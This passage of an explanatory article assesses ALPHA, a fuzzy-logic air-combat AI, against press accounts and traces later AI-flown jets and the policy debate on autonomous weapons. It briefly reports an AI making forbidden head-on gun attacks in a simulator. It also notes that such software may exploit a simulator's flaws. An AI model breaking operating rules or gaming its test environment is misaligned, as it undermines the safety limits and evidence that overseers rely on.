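Only the decision step is more than 250 times faster than a blink. For the full cycle to reach that ratio, a blink would have to last over 1.6 seconds. Reilly included taking in and organising the sensor data in her "less than a millisecond", but that figure applies only to the decision step. Ernest and Cohen suggest that sensors with their own processors could take over the data handling and make ALPHA faster, but the system they timed did not use such sensors.

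Ernest and Cohen put the average human reaction time to something seen at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, which makes ALPHA's full cycle roughly 23 to 46 times faster. People need even longer to think of a plan and agree on it with others.

It is less clear how much this speed helped ALPHA win. In their December 2015 commentary, Ernest and Cohen argued that reacting and coordinating hundreds of times faster than people would be a great advantage. But long-range fights take minutes. Two fighters that start 100 km apart and close at 1,500 miles per hour, the speed that Reilly mentions, take about two and a half minutes to meet. In a quarter of a second, they get about 170 metres closer. A delay that short would rarely decide whether a missile fired from tens of kilometres away hits.

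Speed probably helped more with coordination. ALPHA could revise the plans of four aircraft together many times a second, while a person flying two would have to divide their attention between them. Adding a delay to ALPHA's responses would have shown how much of its success came from speed rather than tactics, but Ernest and Cohen do not report trying this.

Better information may also have contributed. Lee told Reilly that ALPHA seemed to know his intentions and reacted instantly when he launched a missile. ALPHA's inputs included the number of shots the enemy had taken, but Ernest and Cohen do not explain how its sensors detected a launch. A real pilot may get no immediate warning of a missile fired from far away. If the simulation reported each launch at once, some of ALPHA's apparent awareness came from data a real aircraft might not have.

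### From a desktop PC to a Raspberry Pi

Reports also mixed up the computer that trained ALPHA, the one that ran it and the one that could have run it.

Ernest and Cohen trained ALPHA on what they call a budget desktop PC, which Reilly says cost $500. This is the more surprising hardware claim, because training took far more computing than running the finished program. For the speed measurements, ALPHA ran alongside AFSIM on a single 3.2 GHz processor core.

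The most popular detail in the story was the Raspberry Pi, a $35 computer the size of a credit card. The computer's makers emailed Ernest to check it. Raspberry Pi's *ALPHA vs. The Pro* reports his confirmation that a $35 computer had enough processing power for ALPHA to react to events in the simulation. Discover was careful to say that the program had run on a laptop and could "theoretically" run on a Raspberry Pi. The Defense Department information centre DSIAC reposted the university's story in October. DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016) opens with the claim that ALPHA won using "no more than the processing power" of a Raspberry Pi, which readers could easily take to mean that it ran on one. WVXU and The Washington Times reported that it did.

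Ernest's claim is plausible. The Raspberry Pi 3, which cost $35 in 2016, had 1.2 GHz cores. Based on clock speed alone, the 6.5-millisecond cycle would take about 17 milliseconds on one core, and probably several times longer because each core also did less work per clock tick. Even at 100 milliseconds per cycle, ALPHA would have updated its decisions ten times a second. AFSIM would have needed a separate computer. But neither the paper nor the announcement includes a timing on a Raspberry Pi, and nothing in them suggests that Lee fought a program running on one.

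### The journal

Route Fifty and Discover both reported that the results were in the *Journal of Defense Management*, which made the findings sound like established research. Ernest and Cohen more modestly called their paper a white paper.

The journal belonged to OMICS, an Indian publisher of several hundred open-access journals. Ernest and Cohen's commentary in the same issue ends with an OMICS advertisement inviting submissions, and a library catalogue lists their ALPHA paper under Longdom Publishing, an OMICS brand. In August 2016, two months after the university's announcement, the US Federal Trade Commission sued OMICS, accusing it of deceiving researchers about its journals.

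In March 2019 the US District Court for the District of Nevada ruled for the commission in *Federal Trade Commission vs. OMICS Group Inc*. The judge found that OMICS had misrepresented its peer review, the checking of papers by experts before publication. Reviews often took only days and produced no comments. In 2012 a journalist from *Science* sent two OMICS journals papers with deliberate, serious errors, and both accepted them without any real criticism. The commission calculated from OMICS's own documents that only 49 percent of 69,000 published articles showed signs of any review. The court ordered OMICS, its owner and two related companies to pay $50.1 million, according to the FTC. A divided appeals court upheld the decision in 2020, the law firm Manatt reported.

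These findings concern the publisher as a whole and do not establish how the journal treated the ALPHA paper, which it received on 18 December 2015 and accepted on 19 March 2016. Three months is long enough for a proper review and much longer than the few days in the court's examples, but the dates alone cannot prove that one took place. Publication in this journal therefore adds little support to the authors' claims. Even a careful reviewer could not have checked the claim about Lee from the paper, which contains no scores or records of his fights.

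## AI-flown combat aircraft and the debate over them, 2016 to 2026

Thales, a French defence and electronics company, bought Psibernetix in June 2019. Aviation Today's *Thales Acquires Artificial Intelligence Company Psibernetix* reported that neither company disclosed the price and that Ernest stayed on after the sale. Thales wanted to build "Certifiable AI", software that engineers can explain and check well enough for safety-critical use. Thales wrote in its press release that ALPHA had "consistently defeated the world's top pilots" in simulation, but ALPHA's developers had named only one defeated opponent, Lee, an air battle manager.

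Thales kept using the technology for pilot training, ALPHA's original purpose. Later in 2019, its engineers demonstrated training software built on redesigned Psibernetix algorithms. Defense Daily's *Thales Expands on Psibernetix AI for Smarter Fighter Pilot Training Software* describes the software as learning from and reacting to what human pilots do. That would go beyond ALPHA, which could change a few built-in settings during a fight but could not write new rules.

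### Reinforcement learning and AlphaDogfight

The next famous AI win over a pilot came in August 2020, at the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Heron had trained its program with deep reinforcement learning, a different method from ALPHA's fuzzy logic.

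Like EVE, reinforcement learning improves a program by having it fly many simulated fights and scoring the results. ALPHA's training changed its rules and the meanings of words such as "close". In a deep neural network, which has neither, training changes stored numbers called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by these weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers, ending with, for example, a probability for each possible action.

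Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a hard left turn a probability of 0.50. It makes the turn and then scores better than it usually does from that position. The training algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to make the turn more likely, perhaps raising its probability to 0.51. If the score were worse than usual, the algorithm would lower the probability instead.

Later rewards usually count for less. If a reward loses 1 percent of its value for every tenth of a second that passes, a kill worth 100 points ten seconds after the turn adds

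100 × 0.99^100 ≈ 37 points

to the turn's credit. EVE gave each version of ALPHA one total score for a mission, so good and bad rules survived or disappeared together. Reinforcement learning can judge individual actions, which helps it train networks with millions of weights. But nobody can read a weight the way an engineer reads "if the enemy is close and fast, turn hard".

AlphaDogfight was a better-documented test than Lee's fights. The opponent was a serving fighter pilot, the score was public and Heron's program had beaten rival programs first. Five fights is still a small sample, and the contest covered only one-on-one combat at close range with guns. The simulator gave Heron's program the exact position of its opponent, which real sensors cannot do. The program also made head-on gun attacks that US training rules forbid because of the collision risk. ALPHA attempted a broader problem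 that included missiles, limited radar coverage and teamwork, but the evidence that it succeeded is weaker.

### From simulators to real jets

In 2020 the University of Cincinnati quoted an Engadget article that cited ALPHA as background to a fight between an autonomous drone and a piloted aircraft, planned for July 2021. The first real dogfight between a human pilot and an AI took place in 2023, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The AI flew the Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and the Air Force did not announce who won.

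Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

In April 2026 the X-62A took on a task closer to ALPHA's. In a test project called HAVE HEAT, its AI used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet into position against another aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a two-seat training jet. The Air Force's account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler), does not give the number of attempts or say whether the T-38 tried to escape. The tests therefore demonstrate that software can find and approach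 a real aircraft using a real sensor, but not that it can beat one that fights back.

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The jet is one of a small group of F-16s fitted with the kit in a project called VENOM. The kit controls the jet and its sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. DARPA plans to use these F-16s to test AI for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

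Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that the Air Force intends to fly alongside its crewed fighters, have already tried some of these tactics. On 26 October 2026, two FQ-44A CCAs made by Anduril flew together over Nevada and carried out coordinated air combat manoeuvres, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*. They used Shield AI's Hivemind software. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that this was the first time CCAs had flown beyond-visual-range tactics in formation. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributed the news to the vendor.

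| | Method | Type of combat | Opponent | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHA, 2015–16 | Genetic fuzzy tree | Teams with missiles, beyond visual range | Lee; other programs | Simulator |
| AlphaDogfight winner, 2020 | Deep reinforcement learning | One against one with guns, close range | F-16 pilot; other programs | Simulator |
| X-62A, 2023 | Machine learning | One against one, close range | Crewed F-16 | Real aircraft |
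| X-62A, April 2026 | AI guided by an infrared sensor | Intercepts | T-38 | Real aircraft |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | AI agent, type unstated | Flight tests | – | Real aircraft |
| Two FQ-44As, October 2026 | Hivemind | Coordinated tactics, beyond visual range | – | Real aircraft |

Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. ALPHA had started with combat beyond visual range in 2015. It could do so because AFSIM supplied a combined sensor picture, and a missed shot or a collision did no real harm.

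There is no evidence that ALPHA's code has flown any of these aircraft. Neither DARPA's account of VENOM nor Kohler's of the X-62A mentions ALPHA, Psibernetix or fuzzy logic. The clearest connection is the Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored ALPHA. Terry Wilson of the laboratory is VENOM's deputy program manager. Heron's work is more directly linked to the 2026 flights because Shield AI bought the company in 2021, but the purchase alone does not show how much of Heron's software went into Hivemind.

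### What the software decided

In the simulator, ALPHA chose its tactics, picked its targets and fired. The AI in the 2026 flights had less authority.

On the VENOM F-16s, the AI flies the aircraft while a pilot in the cockpit monitors it and can take over by flipping a switch. In the X-62A's infrared tests, the AI chose how to steer towards a target. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users.

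People assign a CCA its task, and software works out the flying. In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A, the test version of the FQ-44A, what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". The aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. An automatically generated summary attached to Καραϊωσηφίδης's article describes a similar arrangement for the pair of FQ-44As, with an operator on the ground giving general instructions.

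None of this settles who would decide to shoot in a war. "High-level directive" could mean "attack that aircraft" or "keep enemy fighters out of this area", and the second leaves the software far more to decide.

### The case for autonomy

Psibernetix argued on its website, which Aviation Today quoted, that pilots must assess their position and react "in microseconds", and that future aircraft will need reactions faster than a person's. "Microseconds" is an exaggeration, since ALPHA itself took thousands of microseconds for each full cycle. Fast reactions matter more in a gun fight, where a chance to shoot may last a fraction of a second, than in ALPHA's long-range fights.

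A better reason to use AI pilots is that an enemy can jam the link to a remotely piloted aircraft, while software on board can keep flying without it. But jamming also cuts off the person who would approve a shot. An air force then has to choose between an aircraft that holds its fire when it loses contact, which gives the enemy a strong reason to jam, and one that keeps following earlier orders even though the situation may have changed.

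Uncrewed aircraft also reduce the risk to pilots. Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot writing for Shield AI, argues that collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) would give the United States the numbers, affordability and survivability to regain an advantage it has lost to rivals with modern fighters and air defences. His employer sells software for these aircraft, but the US Air Force also backs them. It has ordered two types of CCA into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*.

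Most of these benefits come from having many cheap aircraft with nobody inside. They require software that can fly and keep formation, because a fighter pilot cannot steer several other jets by hand, but they do not by themselves require software that chooses whom to attack. The pressure to delegate that choice too comes from workload, since every decision left to the pilot adds to it. Trevithick and Altman cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots controlling CCAs risk "drowning in data".

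### Simulation, surprise and trust

Software that wins in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's unrealistic features, such as a missile model that is too easy to dodge. The X-62A's developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights leading up to and including the 2023 dogfights, a process of adapting to real flight that ALPHA never went through.

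The HAVE HEAT tests narrowed the gap by using a real infrared sensor, but they included too few intercepts to measure rare failures. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded at the first attempt and were independent of each other, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Flying that many is expensive, so developers will keep relying on simulation for most of their evidence, and the quality of the simulator will limit the value of that evidence.

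More tests would still not cover an opponent who changes tactics. Bradley writes that air combat taught him that "the enemy gets a vote". He means this as an argument for CCAs, but it is also a good argument for caution about them. An enemy who loses to a certain manoeuvre will study it, and one who recovers a crashed CCA may be able to copy its software and practise against it. The enemy could then run as many simulated fights as it liked to find a weakness in either a neural network or a set of fuzzy rules, and it could also read the fuzzy rules.

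Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's VENOM work until July 2026, said that AI could help people manage the complexity of combat beyond visual range, but that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

Kendall, who was more willing to trust the AI, told Copp after his 2024 flight that he would trust it with the ability to launch weapons. His flight was a demonstration with safety precautions and a cooperative opponent, so he could see well how the AI flew but learned very little about its judgement in war. The Air Force's CCAs have since begun live-fire tests, which makes the rules on when they may shoot more pressing.

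### Rules on lethal force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

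The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people interpret it that way.

If ALPHA had flown armed aircraft the way it flew simulated ones, it would have been an autonomous weapon under this definition. A CCA that attacks only an aircraft its human partner has marked would be semi-autonomous. One told to clear an area of enemy fighters would be harder to classify, because its status depends on whether the pilot has selected a "target group" or only a place. There was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's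 definitions.

The department is meanwhile reorganising itself around such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but by late 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty. An expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a text that most support. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

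Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, to ban those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The first ban would probably not cover a program that attacked only enemy fighters, because a fighter is a military object, even with a pilot inside. Whether the second covered it would depend on how well its users could predict its effects, and ALPHA's readable rules might make it easier to predict than a neural network.

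### Whether readable rules would help

Thales gave this advantage as its reason for the purchase. It wrote that genetic fuzzy trees let engineers mathematically verify and validate an AI's decisions, so that customers can certify and trust the result.

The claim about verification is reasonable in principle, although the published proofs cover much smaller systems than ALPHA. The claim about validation goes too far, because choosing the right specification requires tests and the judgement of people who know air combat.

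Readable rules would be most useful after something went wrong. If a CCA shot at the wrong aircraft, investigators could work out which rules had fired, how strongly and on what inputs, and then correct the faulty one. With a neural network, they could reproduce the mistake by replaying the inputs, but its cause would be much harder to find, and retraining to remove it might alter other behaviour.

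Being able to read ALPHA's rules is less help in predicting a whole fight, because an engineer can understand each rule and still be unable to foresee what hundreds of them will do together against an enemy who reacts.

Pilots' trust in CCAs may depend on experience flying with them. In early December 2026, four CCAs flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that pilots gain "intangibles like trust in the CCA" in such exercises. He also mentioned checking that "the button I push to say 'target'" works. Pilots come to trust a human wingman by flying together, without reading a list of the wingman's rules, and Bartlett expects much the same with CCAs.

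The safety rules in HAVE HOLIDAYS suggest a way to get some of ALPHA's advantage without ALPHA's method. Engineers can constrain a neural network with a few simple limits, such as a minimum altitude or a boundary the aircraft may not cross, and check those limits thoroughly even if they cannot interpret the network. This works best for limits based on things the aircraft can measure reliably. It can measure its own altitude far more reliably than it can tell whether a distant radar contact is hostile.
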